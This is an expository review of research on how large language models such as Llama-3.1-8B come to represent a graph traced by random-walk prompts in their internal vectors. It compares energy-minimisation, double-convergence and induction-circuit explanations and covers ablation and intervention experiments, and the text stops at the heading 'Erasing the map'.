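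For comparison, if the arrangement had nothing to do with the map, the normalised energy would on average equal the number of edges divided by the number of pairs, which is 4/6, or 0.67, for the ring of four and 24/120, or 0.2, for the 4×4 grid. The normalised energies that Park and colleagues plot for the grid all lie between about 0.01 and 0.05, which suggests that they used a different divisor. The shape of their curves is therefore more informative than the values.

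Park and colleagues argue that their results don't come from the trivial minimum, where all the words have identical vectors. The energy never reaches zero, the words remain distinct in the PCA plots, and a model with identical vectors could hardly predict each word's neighbours. They also repeated the analysis after rescaling the vectors to a standard spread, which rules out the trivial minimum. The curves looked similar but were noisier, especially for the rings.

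Energy and PCA can still give different results. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with a ring of sixteen words. The first two principal components showed only part of the ring at 200 words of context, but showed it clearly at 1,400. A better match should have lowered the normalised energy, but it rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828 ± 0.076. The rise is within the uncertainty, so the energy may not have changed at all. A likely reason for the mismatch is that the energy adds up distances in all 4,096 dimensions, while the plot shows only two, so the ring can become clear in the plot without much change in the total. The paper also weights each word by its number of neighbours, but this can't explain the mismatch, because every word on a ring has two neighbours and the weighting only rescales the energy.

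Dirichlet energy is also limited because its main sum covers only immediate neighbours. Lepori and colleagues therefore added a *distance correlation*, which compares the distance between each pair of vectors with the number of steps between their words on the map. On the grid, "apple" is six steps from "phone" and two from "milk", so its vector should be much further from the vector for "phone" than from the one for "milk".

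### What happens as the prompt grows

As the context grows from 200 to 400 to 1,400 words, the sixteen averages at layer 26 look more like the grid. Their layout is still too wide in the middle and too narrow around the edges, which Park and colleagues attribute to the walk visiting the four central words more often. If they are right, the vectors reflect how often a word has occurred as well as its position in the grid.

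The arrangement of the vectors also changes across layers within a single pass through the model, starting out closer to the pretrained one and ending closer to the one in the prompt. On the ring of fruits and vegetables, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" are fairly close at layer 6, as expected from their pretrained meanings. By layer 26 they are on almost opposite sides, as they are on the ring, and the separation is greater in longer prompts. Clear grids also appear only in the deeper layers.

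Park and colleagues then plotted energy and accuracy against context length. At layers 18 and 30, energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. They interpret this to mean that the model learns the structure of the map before it can make valid predictions. They propose that the model runs something like an internal search for the arrangement with the lowest energy.

On a logarithmic scale of context length, accuracy rises slowly at first and then much faster after a fairly sharp bend. Park and colleagues located the bend by fitting two straight lines. In the published version of the paper, it comes after about 26 examples for the sixteen-word grid and about 13 for the ten-word ring. They found the same pattern in grids of up to 361 words and rings of up to 1,000. The context needed to reach the bend grows with the size of the map, roughly following a power law.

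The timing is suggestive, but it supports less than they claim. The two curves change one after the other, but both changes could be caused by something else, such as the number of word pairs the model has seen. The prompt at that point also contains too little information for the model to infer the whole map. The grid has 24 edges, and a walk of 26 words takes only 25 steps. Because a random walk often retraces its steps, it will have missed many edges by then. The vectors at the energy minimum therefore can't contain the complete grid that the pictures show at 1,400 words. The averages may also make the map look more complete than it is in any one prompt, because they combine walks that started in different places.

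The paper calls the reorganisation "sudden", which fits the accuracy curve better than the geometry. The accuracy curve has a bend, but according to the caption to the energy plots, the model "continuously develops" its representation.

### The memorisation baseline

A model could score well on this task without any map by looking up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt. Park and colleagues call this the *memorisation solution* and calculated how quickly it would succeed. They assumed that it scores 1 if the current word has appeared before and 0 if it hasn't. If there are n words and each position in the prompt is an independent random draw, the probability that a given word has appeared at least once in l positions is

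p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l.

The fraction is the chance that one draw misses the word, and raising it to the power l gives the chance that all l draws miss it. For 25 words and a prompt of 50,

p = 1 − (24/25)^50 ≈ 0.87.

A stricter version requires at least two earlier appearances. Subtracting the probability of exactly one lowers the figure to 0.60 for the same map and prompt.

Park and colleagues compared both curves with Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words and a grid of 25. They rejected memorisation because Llama's accuracy has a slow phase followed by a fast one, and neither curve does. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, Llama's accuracy was generally below both curves, which they interpret as a hint of a different process.

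This rules out a perfect lookup table, but an imperfect one remains possible. The baseline assumes that one or two sightings are enough for the model to put all of its probability on valid words. A model that needed to see a pair of words several times before copying it reliably would also fall below the curve, and might well improve slowly at first. On the sixteen-word grid, the one-sighting baseline passes 0.99 accuracy after about 72 words, while Llama was at about 0.90 after some 1,000 words in Arditi's replication. Because Llama does worse than a simple table of past moves, its accuracy is not evidence that it uses a more sophisticated method. Arditi argues that a known copying circuit is enough to do the task, and that the grid in the model's representations is a by-product of mixing each word's vector with its neighbour's.

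The formula also fits a random walk only loosely, because a walk doesn't draw words independently. It often returns to a word it has just left, and it can take a long time to reach the far corner. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) instead uses counts from the actual walks, checking at each position whether the current word had already been followed by another word once, or twice. The paper treats the resulting curves as showing when copying becomes possible, and explicitly not as an upper limit on what a model could learn about the graph. A model that had inferred the map could in principle exceed these curves by predicting moves it had never seen.

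*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tests for predictions of that kind. The walk takes place on a hidden 4×4 grid, and each position has four words. At each step, the prompt shows one of the current position's words, chosen at random, but never the position itself. The researchers left some valid transitions between words out of the prompt and then tested the model on them. After 2,048 tokens, the model still gave the words that completed these transitions higher scores than words from non-adjacent positions.

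The model couldn't have produced this result by looking up past word pairs, because these pairs hadn't appeared before. It must have used some similarity between words that belong to the same position, such as the words that tend to come before and after them. This is stronger evidence against pure memorisation than the shape of an accuracy curve. However, this task is harder than the original, and a model may use a different method when copying is enough.

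### Other models and other maps

Park and colleagues repeated the main experiments on four more models: Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In all of them, the arrangement came to resemble the map, and the energy reached its minimum before accuracy began to improve. The pictures depended on the choice of layer and components, and always plotting the first two components of the last layer would have shown fewer rings. The grids and honeycombs come from each model's last layer, but the rings come from earlier layers that differ from model to model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the ring is in the second and third components instead of the first two.

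Lepori and colleagues found the same effect in Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and in OLMo-2-13B, on grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words. They tried many random assignments of words to positions, so the result is unlikely to depend on a particular assignment. As the context grew, energy generally fell and distance correlation rose. In some combinations of model and map, however, the structure formed early and then deteriorated, which counts against the idea that more context steadily brings the vectors closer to the map.

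Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, tested three Qwen3 models on five maps, including a grid of triangles and a torus (a grid whose opposite edges join up). They measured the structure by training a *linear probe* rather than relying on PCA to find the right directions. The probe is a simple formula that reduces each word's vector to two coordinates (four for the torus) and predicts that two words are neighbours if their coordinates are close. It did clearly better than chance on walks it hadn't been trained on, even though these had only 48 to 80 words.

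That is far shorter than the 1,400-word walks behind the clearest PCA plots, but the two methods detect different things. PCA finds the directions in which the words differ most. The probe was trained on 500 examples to find whichever directions reveal the map, even if the words differ only slightly along them. The vectors may therefore contain information about neighbours long before it is strong enough to determine their overall shape.

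The model doesn't seem to use one fixed plane for every map described in a prompt. In the replication by jackransome, different walks over the same layout put the map in nearly the same plane of Llama's 4,096-dimensional space. When the same sixteen words were moved to new positions on the grid, the planes barely overlapped, and with new words in new positions, they were almost unrelated. jackransome also tried several new map shapes and recovered them, including one that looked like a three-dimensional object flattened to two dimensions by PCA.

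Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017) found a parallel in people. In *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, they reconstructed a map-like arrangement of objects from brain scans of people who had learned how the objects were related.

### A new order for the days of the week

Unlike the words in the grid, the days of the week already have an order that can interfere with a new one. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and prompted Llama-3.1-8B with random pairs of neighbours from that ring, none of which were neighbours in the calendar. The first two principal components of the model's representations still reflected the usual order of the week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

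In the first two principal components at layer 21, lines drawn between the new neighbours crossed the calendar circle to form a star. In the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a ring. The vectors contained both arrangements in different directions, and the calendar order accounted for more of the differences between the words.

This is possible because principal components are at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two days is the sum of their squared distances in each plane (plus whatever remains in other directions). Monday can stay next to Tuesday in the calendar plane and be far from it in the new one. The Dirichlet energy splits up in the same way. On the calendar circle alone, a ring that connected every second day would have a normalised energy of 0.35, compared with 0.11 for the calendar's own order. If that circle doesn't change, its part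 of the energy can't fall, so any decrease has to come from other directions. Park and colleagues calculated the energy for each pair of components separately and found that the decrease took place in the third and fourth.

Llama's predictions changed more thoroughly than its vectors. At first, the model predicted each day's neighbours in the ordinary week. Its accuracy measured against the ordinary week fell quickly once the prompt contradicted that order, then declined slowly from a low level as its predictions shifted to the new order. With enough examples, the model did well on the shuffled ring, although the ordinary week was still the largest pattern in its vectors.

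*Structured In-Context Task Representations* (Park et al., 2024), an earlier workshop version of this work, describes the examples in the prompt as overriding the pretrained meaning. The 2025 paper says that the new structure "is unable to dominate" the old one. The earlier description fits the model's predictions, while the later one fits its vectors.

In the plot of the first two components for the ring of fruits and vegetables, "apple" and "orange" moved to opposite sides, and the old arrangement seemed to disappear. The two words might still be close in the components that the plot leaves out. The ring may then differ from the weekdays only in degree, with the larger pattern in each case taking the first two components and the smaller one appearing in later components. If so, a familiar word that gets a new role in a prompt may keep most of its old meaning alongside that role.

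## Why the graph's shape appears in the representations

A graph-tracing prompt never describes the graph, yet the averaged word vectors come to resemble it. Park and colleagues suggest that the model searches for an arrangement of the words with low energy. Later researchers explain the same shape as a side effect of attention, which blends each word's vector with those of its neighbours. The two explanations are mathematically close, so the disagreement is mainly about why the energy falls.

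### Energy minimisation

The energy Park and colleagues refer to is Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words in the graph. They formally hypothesise only that this energy falls as the context grows, not that the model carries out an internal search. They connect this hypothesis to earlier work on small transformers, in which researchers proposed that in-context learning is a hidden form of optimisation.

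To see why low energy should produce a picture of the map, it helps to take the vectors one dimension at a time. Each dimension gives every word one number, and such a list of numbers is a *pattern* over the map. The energy of the vectors is the sum of the energies of their patterns. On the ring apple–fig–pear–onion, every possible pattern is a combination of these four:

| Pattern | apple | fig | pear | onion | Energy |
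|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First ring pattern | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second ring pattern | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

The energies in the last column are calculated after scaling each pattern so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, which makes them comparable. Smooth patterns, in which neighbours have similar numbers, have low energy, and rough patterns have high energy.

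The constant pattern has the lowest energy, but it gives every word the same value. The two ring patterns have the next lowest energy. Using them as coordinates puts "apple" at (1, 0), "fig" at (0, 1), "pear" at (−1, 0) and "onion" at (0, −1), the corners of a square in the right order. Mathematicians call this a *spectral embedding* and use it to draw graphs. In general, z⁽¹⁾ is the constant pattern, and each later z⁽ᵏ⁾ is the pattern with the lowest energy among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The drawing uses z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ as coordinates.

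Park and colleagues prove that PCA recovers these coordinates from vectors that minimise the energy, as long as the vectors are not degenerate. Any set of word vectors breaks down into patterns u_k at right angles to one another, each with a strength σ_k, and the total energy is

E = Σ σ_k² E(u_k).

Without a constraint, the energy is lowest when every strength is zero. The theorem therefore requires the strengths to be at least ε_1 > ε_2 > … > ε_s > 0. The energy is then lowest when each strength equals its minimum, with the largest strength given to the pattern with the least energy, the second largest to the next pattern, and so on. The constant pattern is strongest, but PCA removes it by subtracting the average vector, which leaves z⁽²⁾ and z⁽³⁾ as the first two principal components.

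The match in Llama-3.1-8B is good for two of the three maps. Park and colleagues measured it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.95 for both components on the grid, and 0.94 and 0.93 on the ring, but only about 0.75 on the honeycomb, an angle of roughly 42 degrees.

However, finding the graph's shape in the representations doesn't show that the model is minimising anything, because any process that leaves smooth patterns stronger than rough ones will produce much the same picture. The theorem also assumes the minimum strengths, which something in the model would have to enforce.

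### Connected maps and the bend in accuracy

Park and colleagues also use energy minimisation to explain why accuracy starts to climb at a particular context length. Suppose the prompt has shown only two edges of the ring so far, apple–fig and pear–onion. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) then has zero energy, because it gives both words in a pair the same value. PCA of a minimiser would show only two points, one for each pair. In general, a graph in q separate pieces has q patterns with zero energy, and these patterns distinguish words only by which piece they belong to. A recognisable picture should therefore appear only once the known edges connect most of the words.

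This resembles *bond percolation*, a standard problem in physics and graph theory that starts with unconnected nodes and adds edges between them at random. At first the graph consists of small clusters, but beyond a critical density of edges, one large cluster connects much of it. Park and colleagues suggest that the bend in the accuracy curve may mark a similar transition.

Their other evidence comes from maps of different sizes. On grids with m words along each side, the context length at the bend grows as a power of m:

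context at the bend ≈ C × m^a, where C and a are constants.

Such a grid has m² words, so this is also a power law in the number of words, with half the exponent. Park and colleagues found similar trends on other maps but call the percolation analogy "still loose". Their graphs are small enough that their size can distort the transition, and they estimate that a proper test would need graphs that vary in size by at least a factor of a hundred.

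A power law alone is weak evidence for percolation, because simple memorisation also produces one. In the memorisation formula, the context length needed to have seen half the words is about 0.69 times the number of words, a power law with an exponent of 1. The measured exponent would support percolation only if it matched the one percolation predicts and differed from 1.

The percolation analogy also fits the prompts poorly. A random walk moves only along edges, so the words it has visited are always connected and never form the separate clusters seen in percolation. Separate clusters can form in the ring prompts, which list random pairs of neighbours. But on the ten-word ring, the accuracy curve bends after about 13 examples, and 13 random pairs cover only seven or eight of the ten edges on average, even if every example is a complete pair. The ring is therefore usually still in two or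 three pieces at the bend, although the largest piece may contain more than half the words.

### Double convergence

Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, object that the energy theory does not explain why a model should minimise energy. They add that models never reach the trivial minimum of zero, although it is easy to find. The objection carries some weight because Yang had formulated the energy theory in Park and colleagues' paper, on which Tanaka had also worked. Yang, Tanaka and Hu now attribute both the falling energy and the map-like picture to *double convergence*, in which the vectors settle down as the context gets longer and again as they pass through the layers.

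#### What the theory assumes

The theory takes the model's attention pattern as given, without explaining it. It assumes that each layer divides its attention among four targets: occurrences of the current word, occurrences of its neighbours on the map, all words in the prompt, and the first token. When a layer attends to neighbours, it has to spread its attention over all their earlier occurrences, roughly in proportion to how often each neighbour has appeared. The theory also assumes that the feedforward networks don't strengthen rough patterns enough to undo the effect of attention.

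Yang and colleagues checked the attention assumption on Llama-3.1-8B and found that over 72% of attention went to the same word, its neighbours or the first token. For comparison, attention spread evenly over a long walk on the 4×4 grid would put about 28% on the current word and its neighbours. But the 72% includes attention to the first token, which mixes in nothing from a neighbour, so that figure doesn't show how much mixing there is.

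#### The two convergences

The first convergence happens within a layer. Under these assumptions, all the vectors for a given word approach a single point, which depends on the word but not on its position in the prompt. At position k, a vector is at most γ/√k from that point, where γ is constant up to slowly growing factors, so quadrupling the context roughly halves the bound.

The second takes place from layer to layer, as attention moves these points. Leaving out the feedforward network, the point z_x for word x changes as follows:

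new z_x = a z_x + b × (weighted average of the neighbours' points) + a term that is the same for every word.

Here a and b are the shares of attention that go to the same word and to its neighbours. The last term shifts all the words together, so PCA removes it. The other terms strengthen smooth patterns relative to the others. In each basic pattern, the average over a word's neighbours is a fixed number λ times the word's own value. λ is 1 for the constant pattern, close to 1 for very smooth patterns and −1 for the alternating one. One layer multiplies each pattern by a + bλ, or by 1 + a + bλ once the residual stream adds the old vector back in.

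If a and b are both 0.2, a single layer without the residual stream multiplies a smooth pattern with λ = 0.9 by 0.38 and a rough pattern with λ = −0.9 by 0.02. The rough pattern's strength relative to the smooth one therefore falls to about 5% of what it was. With the residual stream, the factors are 1.38 and 1.02, and the same relative reduction takes about ten layers. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude that the residual stream slows the process but does not stop it.

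Their main theorem extends this to the limit where the context length goes to infinity, followed by the number of layers. The strength of the rough patterns relative to the smoothest non-constant ones goes to zero, so the smooth patterns that produce the map dominate. The theorem doesn't determine how close a network with 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, gets to this limit.

#### What it explains

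Double convergence explains why the energy falls without reaching zero. The rough patterns, which contribute most of the energy, fade, but the smooth ones remain. Yang and colleagues scaled Llama's vectors to the same overall size at each layer and measured the energy of each pattern separately. The total energy fell from layer to layer, but the energy in the two smoothest patterns rose.

It also explains how the walk's more frequent visits to the central words make Llama's grid too narrow around the edges. According to Yang and colleagues, attention weights each neighbour by how often the walk has visited it. "Bird" has the neighbours "apple", "car" and "milk", which the walk visits in the ratio 2:3:4, so "milk", in the middle of the grid, affects the position of "bird" twice as much as "apple" does in the corner. The layout they calculated with these weights closely resembles Llama's.

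The theory fits the results for the days of the week less well. Yang and colleagues argue that the prompt suppresses a word's pretrained meaning because much of that meaning forms rough patterns on the new map. On a shuffled ring that links every second day, λ is −0.22 for the calendar circle and 0.62 for the new ring, so every layer should strengthen the new ring relative to the calendar circle. But the calendar circle was still larger at layer 21. It may have started out much larger, or the feedforward networks may keep adding calendar information that attention has weakened.

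#### The prediction about noise

Because rough patterns fade, the theory predicts that a model will tolerate errors in the prompt. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave each step of the walk a 1% chance of jumping to a random word. As the prompt grew longer, the proportion of wrong transitions in it stayed constant, but the model predicted fewer and fewer of them, and eventually none.

This confirms the prediction but is weak evidence for the mechanism behind it, because a model that only copied earlier word pairs could produce the same result. After hundreds of words, the prompt will contain "apple" followed by "bird" many times and by a stray word perhaps once, so such a model would rarely rank the stray word first.

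### Neighbour mixing

In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) proposes a simpler mechanism based on *previous-token heads*, attention heads that copy information from the preceding token into the current position. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour on the map, so these heads blend each word's vector with a neighbour's. "Milk" can follow "bird", "house", "plane" or "sand", so its vector, averaged over many occurrences, contains "milk" plus an equal share of all four.

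Arditi modelled this *neighbour mixing* with one formula. If e_i is the original vector for word i and N(i) is the set of its neighbours, the mixed vector is

ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ e_j, summed over all j in N(i),

where |N(i)| is the number of neighbours. Arditi gave each of the sixteen words on the grid a random vector of 4,096 numbers. PCA of these vectors showed a shapeless cloud. After a single mixing step, it showed a clear 4×4 grid. The toy model has no training, no prediction task and no search, so none of these is necessary to produce such a picture.

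#### The ring of four

The same thing happens on the ring of four, where the calculation is short. Let the four words have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, which is nearly true of random vectors in 4,096 dimensions once they have the same length. Every pair of words then starts at a squared distance of 2, and nothing distinguishes neighbours from opposites. After one mixing step,

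- apple becomes apple + ½ fig + ½ onion,
- fig becomes fig + ½ apple + ½ pear,
- pear becomes pear + ½ fig + ½ onion.

The difference between the new "apple" and "fig" is ½ apple − ½ fig − ½ pear + ½ onion, which has a squared length of 4 × ¼ = 1. "Apple" and "pear" have the same two neighbours, whose contributions cancel out, so their squared distance is still 2. The four words now lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, in the same order as on the ring. The energy has fallen from 8 to 4 and the normalised energy from 0.67 to 0.5.

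One mixing step multiplies each of the four patterns in the table by 1 + λ, which is 2 for the constant pattern, 1 for each of the two ring patterns and 0 for the alternating one. Mixing therefore removes the alternating pattern and PCA removes the constant one, leaving the two ring patterns, which form the square. This is the filter in Yang and colleagues' theory, with equal weights on the word and its neighbours and one layer instead of many.

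Neighbour mixing is also close to energy minimisation. The mixing formula moves each vector halfway towards the average of its neighbours and then doubles its length. On a ring, the move towards the average is exactly a step of gradient descent on the Dirichlet energy, so it follows the direction in which the energy falls fastest. Physicists use the same operation to describe how heat spreads through a network, and *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) applies it to attention by treating the tokens as nodes and the attention weights as edges. Park and colleagues' measurements of falling energy are therefore compatible with neighbour mixing. They would be evidence for a search only if the energy fell in a way that mixing couldn't produce.

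#### How far one step reaches

One mixing step has a short range. On the 4×4 grid, again starting from vectors of length 1 at right angles, the squared distance from "apple" becomes 1.17 for "bird" (one step away), 2.25 for "milk" (two steps), 2.75 for "sand" (three steps) and 3 for "phone" (six steps). The mixed vectors of words more than two steps apart share no starting vectors, and the distances for "sand" and "phone" differ only because words with fewer neighbours end up with longer vectors. The mixed vectors therefore contain almost no direct information about long distances. PCA still recovers the whole grid because each word's vector overlaps with those of nearby words, and the patterns that vary most gradually along these overlaps come out strongest.

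The mixing needn't be strong to show up in a plot. On a ring of sixteen words, the two ring components account for 13% of the total spread of random vectors. A full mixing step raises this to 37%. Adding only 30% of the neighbours' average raises it to 22%, still more than any other pair of components. The normalised energy, as Kowalyshyn and colleagues measure it, would then be about 0.79, compared with 1.07 for an arrangement unrelated to the ring. They measured close to 0.8 in Llama on a ring of this size. Llama's vectors are not random, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that fairly weak mixing can produce a visible ring while most of the variation between the words is unrelated to the map.

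#### Why the map moves to a different plane

Neighbour mixing also explains a result that jackransome had not expected. When the same sixteen words were rearranged on the grid, the map appeared in an almost entirely different plane of Llama's vector space. In the toy model, each axis of the map is a weighted sum of the words' vectors, roughly those on one side of the map minus those on the other. Moving the words changes the weights, so the axis changes direction. Energy minimisation doesn't predict this, because the theorem fixes the words' coordinates but not the plane they lie in.

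Disabling the previous-token heads disrupts the grid, as neighbour mixing would suggest.

### Averages and single vectors

If the mixing comes from previous-token heads, no single vector needs to contain information about all of a word's neighbours in the graph. The vector for a "milk" that follows "bird" would contain "milk" and "bird" but nothing about "house", "plane" or "sand". Those other neighbours would appear only in an average over many occurrences of "milk".

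Arditi looked for this in Llama by plotting the vectors at the last 200 positions of a 1,400-word walk, using the same two axes as for the averages. Vectors for the same word formed separate clusters depending on the word before it. Each cluster tended to lie between the averages for the current and preceding words.

In the toy model's ring of four, an "apple" that follows "fig" has the vector apple + fig, and so does a "fig" that follows "apple". The individual vectors therefore form four points, one for each edge of the ring, each shared equally by two words. A square with one word at each corner appears only when each word's vectors are averaged. A real model's vectors must still distinguish the current word from the previous one, so its heads can't work exactly like this, but this extreme case shows how much of the map can come from averaging.

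The clusters are also hard to reconcile with double convergence, in which all the vectors for a word should approach one point. In Llama, the vectors were still apart after 1,200 words. This may be because the theory assumes that attention spreads over all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours, while a previous-token head attends to just one. The vectors would then stay apart however long the prompt became. Over a long walk, previous-token heads would also weight a word's neighbours equally, because each precedes the word equally often, whereas attention to all past occurrences favours the neighbours that the walk visits most. Comparing the grid's exact distortion with that expected from each kind of attention could help to show which contributes more.

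Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because single vectors also change as the context grows. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* studies Gemma-2-27B on a 6×6 grid. It treats the vectors at successive words of a short test walk as points along a path and measures how sharply the path turns. In layers 15 to 25, the path became straighter as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

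Previous-token heads should produce some straightening. If the words in a stretch of the walk are all different and their vectors are at right angles to each other, the path turns by 120 degrees at each word. Adding the preceding word's vector at full strength reduces the turn to 90 degrees. But this effect should be present from the start of the prompt, so it doesn't explain why the path keeps getting straighter.

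### What neighbour mixing leaves unexplained

The map also becomes clear much later than we would expect from neighbour mixing, as Arditi acknowledges. Previous-token heads work from the second word onwards, yet Llama's grid looks better after 1,400 words than after 200. Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens, so at least in their plots, the improvement must come from changes in the vectors themselves rather than from larger samples.

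Arditi suggests that double convergence may give a more complete account. A head that attends to all earlier occurrences of a word's neighbours has more of them to average as the prompt grows, so its output becomes steadier and covers more of the neighbours. Later layers can then mix these outputs further. This would explain the gradual improvement, but it requires heads that can find a word's neighbours throughout the prompt. Induction heads, the other part of the copying circuit, do something similar by attending to words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word. But the grid still appears when Arditi disables the 32 strongest induction heads, so they are probably not essential to it.

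Attention heads also don't copy vectors unchanged. A head multiplies the preceding word's vector by a matrix before adding it. In Llama-3.1-8B this matrix has a rank of at most 128, so it can pass on information about at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, and it may also rotate what it passes on. Arditi mentions this as a limitation of the toy model, and it could make a large difference. Suppose the matrix kept distances the same but moved the neighbours' average into directions that no word's own vector uses. In the ring of four, neighbours would then be at a squared distance of 3 and opposite words at 2, because opposite words have the same neighbours. The alternating pattern, which the simple formula erases, would be stronger than the ring patterns.

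Llama's first two components show a grid rather than an alternating chessboard, so the information its heads pass on probably keeps some of its original direction, or later layers restore it. A researcher could check this by applying the matrices of Llama's actual previous-token heads to its word vectors. Yang and colleagues' theory also leaves out the transformation by these matrices. When they add the residual stream, they assume that a word's old vector combines directly with the average of its neighbours' vectors.

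In the hidden-grid experiment, a model preferred valid transitions that it had never seen. This result is difficult to explain by copying word pairs, but it may be compatible with neighbour mixing. Words that share a hidden position also share neighbours, so mixing should make their vectors more alike, and the model could then treat them similarly. However, the researchers chose the four words at each position from the same category, such as animals or food, so the model may have relied on their pretrained similarity instead.

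Kowalyshyn and colleagues raise a different objection. They arranged the same sixteen words on both a grid and a ring, and built prompts from 100-token segments, each taken at random from a walk on one or the other. When the grid and ring were equally likely, the words' average representations at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B showed both shapes, in different principal components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that a circuit that only accumulated local transitions would have blended the two shapes into one.

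A blend might look the same. Principal components are always orthogonal, so finding the two shapes in orthogonal directions is not surprising in itself. If each word's vector contains some of its grid neighbours' vectors and some of its ring neighbours' vectors, mixing strengthens the smooth patterns of both maps. When the two layouts are largely unrelated, these patterns mostly differ, and PCA could well separate them. Running Arditi's toy model on the combined maps would show whether it does.

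## Whether the model's predictions depend on that shape

The model might use the grid that neighbour mixing leaves in its word vectors, or the grid might have no effect on its predictions. Plots and energy curves would look the same either way, so researchers have changed things inside the network and measured the effect on its predictions. Their results are easier to interpret once we know how a model could follow a graph without a map of it.

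### Tracing a graph by copying

The simplest way is an *induction circuit*, a set of attention heads that together apply the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A". Take a walk that begins "apple bird milk" and later returns to "apple":

1. At "bird", a previous-token head attends to "apple" and adds information about it to the vector. The vector now contains "bird" along with a tag that means "preceded by apple".
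2. At the second "apple", an induction head in a later layer looks for earlier positions tagged "preceded by apple" and finds "bird".
3. The induction head copies "bird" into the vector at the second "apple", which makes "bird" more likely as the next word.

Neither kind of head can do this alone. Without the previous-token head, the vector at "bird" would not show which word came before it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, the two kinds of head together are enough to produce this behaviour in a small two-layer model. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, but the principle is the same.

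Copying works for graph tracing because every word that follows "apple" in a random walk is a neighbour of "apple", so the copied word is always a valid answer. If "bird" has followed "apple" three times and "house" twice, the induction head can spread its attention over all five positions and make both words more likely. It doesn't need information about where "bird" and "house" sit in the rest of the grid. With enough examples, a model could put almost all of its probability on valid neighbours this way.

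### Disabling the heads

Arditi tested whether Llama-3.1-8B depends on this circuit. To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 tokens. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current one the first time, while a previous-token head always attends one position back. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads by how strongly they showed each pattern, then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero while the model read walks on the 4×4 grid.

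| Heads disabled | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Spreading probability evenly over the sixteen words would give about 0.19. Disabling heads can harm a model in ways unrelated to the task, but disabling the 32 random heads, which exclude the top 32 of each kind, made little difference. Llama therefore seems to rely heavily on both parts of the circuit.

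Disabling the top induction heads lowered accuracy, but accuracy still rose as the prompt grew. It levelled off when the top previous-token heads were disabled instead. One likely reason is that a model has many weaker induction heads that can partly replace the strongest ones, but none of them can find the right position without the tags that previous-token heads supply.

Disabling the two kinds of head also affected the geometry differently. The grid was still visible in the PCA plot after the top 32 induction heads were disabled, even though accuracy had fallen by more than half. So a model can have the grid in its representations and still trace the graph poorly. Lepori and colleagues found something similar without disabling anything. The geometry was about equally good whether the walk appeared in the user's message or in the model's own partly written reply, but models predicted valid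 next words reliably only when it was in the reply.

Disabling the top 32 previous-token heads destroyed the grid and most of the accuracy. These heads also write the tags that induction heads rely on, so accuracy would have fallen even if the model didn't use the grid. Arditi concludes that the grid is a by-product of how the model solves the task. The ablations show that copying accounts for most of Llama's accuracy and that the grid and the copying circuit depend on the same heads. They don't settle whether the grid contributes anything itself, because no ablation removed the grid and left the circuit intact.

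### Moving words around the map

Park and colleagues had already tried changing the map directly. They took the vector at the last word of a prompt, say "apple", and gave it the average coordinates of another word, say "sun", along the first two or three principal components. They left the rest of the vector alone. If the model reads a word's position from these components, it should now predict a neighbour of "sun", such as "code" or "mango". They tried this on 1,000 prompts for each map, moving the last word to every other position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target word:

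| Change to the vector | Ring | Grid | Honeycomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |
| Two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |

These are large effects for a change to two or three directions out of 4,096, and the components clearly affect the predictions. But Park and colleagues call the method "rather rudimentary" and the causal relationship incomplete.

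The results also don't show that the model uses the components as a map. If neighbour mixing produces the map, each of its axes is roughly a weighted sum of the sixteen words' vectors. Moving "apple" towards "sun" along these axes would make its vector contain less "apple" and more "sun". An induction head in a later layer might then attend to words that followed "sun", and the model would predict "code" or "mango" by ordinary copying.

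In later layers, the average vector for "sun" may also contain predictions that induction heads have already copied there. Moving "apple" to the coordinates of "sun" could then insert part of the answer. These copied predictions can't be the only source of the components, since the grid still appears without the strongest induction heads, but they could increase the effect.

Two coordinates are enough to give every word its own place on a ring or a grid, yet adding a third component raised the success rate by 16 percentage points on the ring and 11 on the grid. This suggests that something besides position is involved. The third component may help the model identify the target word, but it could also contain finer information about the map, so the result isn't conclusive.

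### Erasing the map

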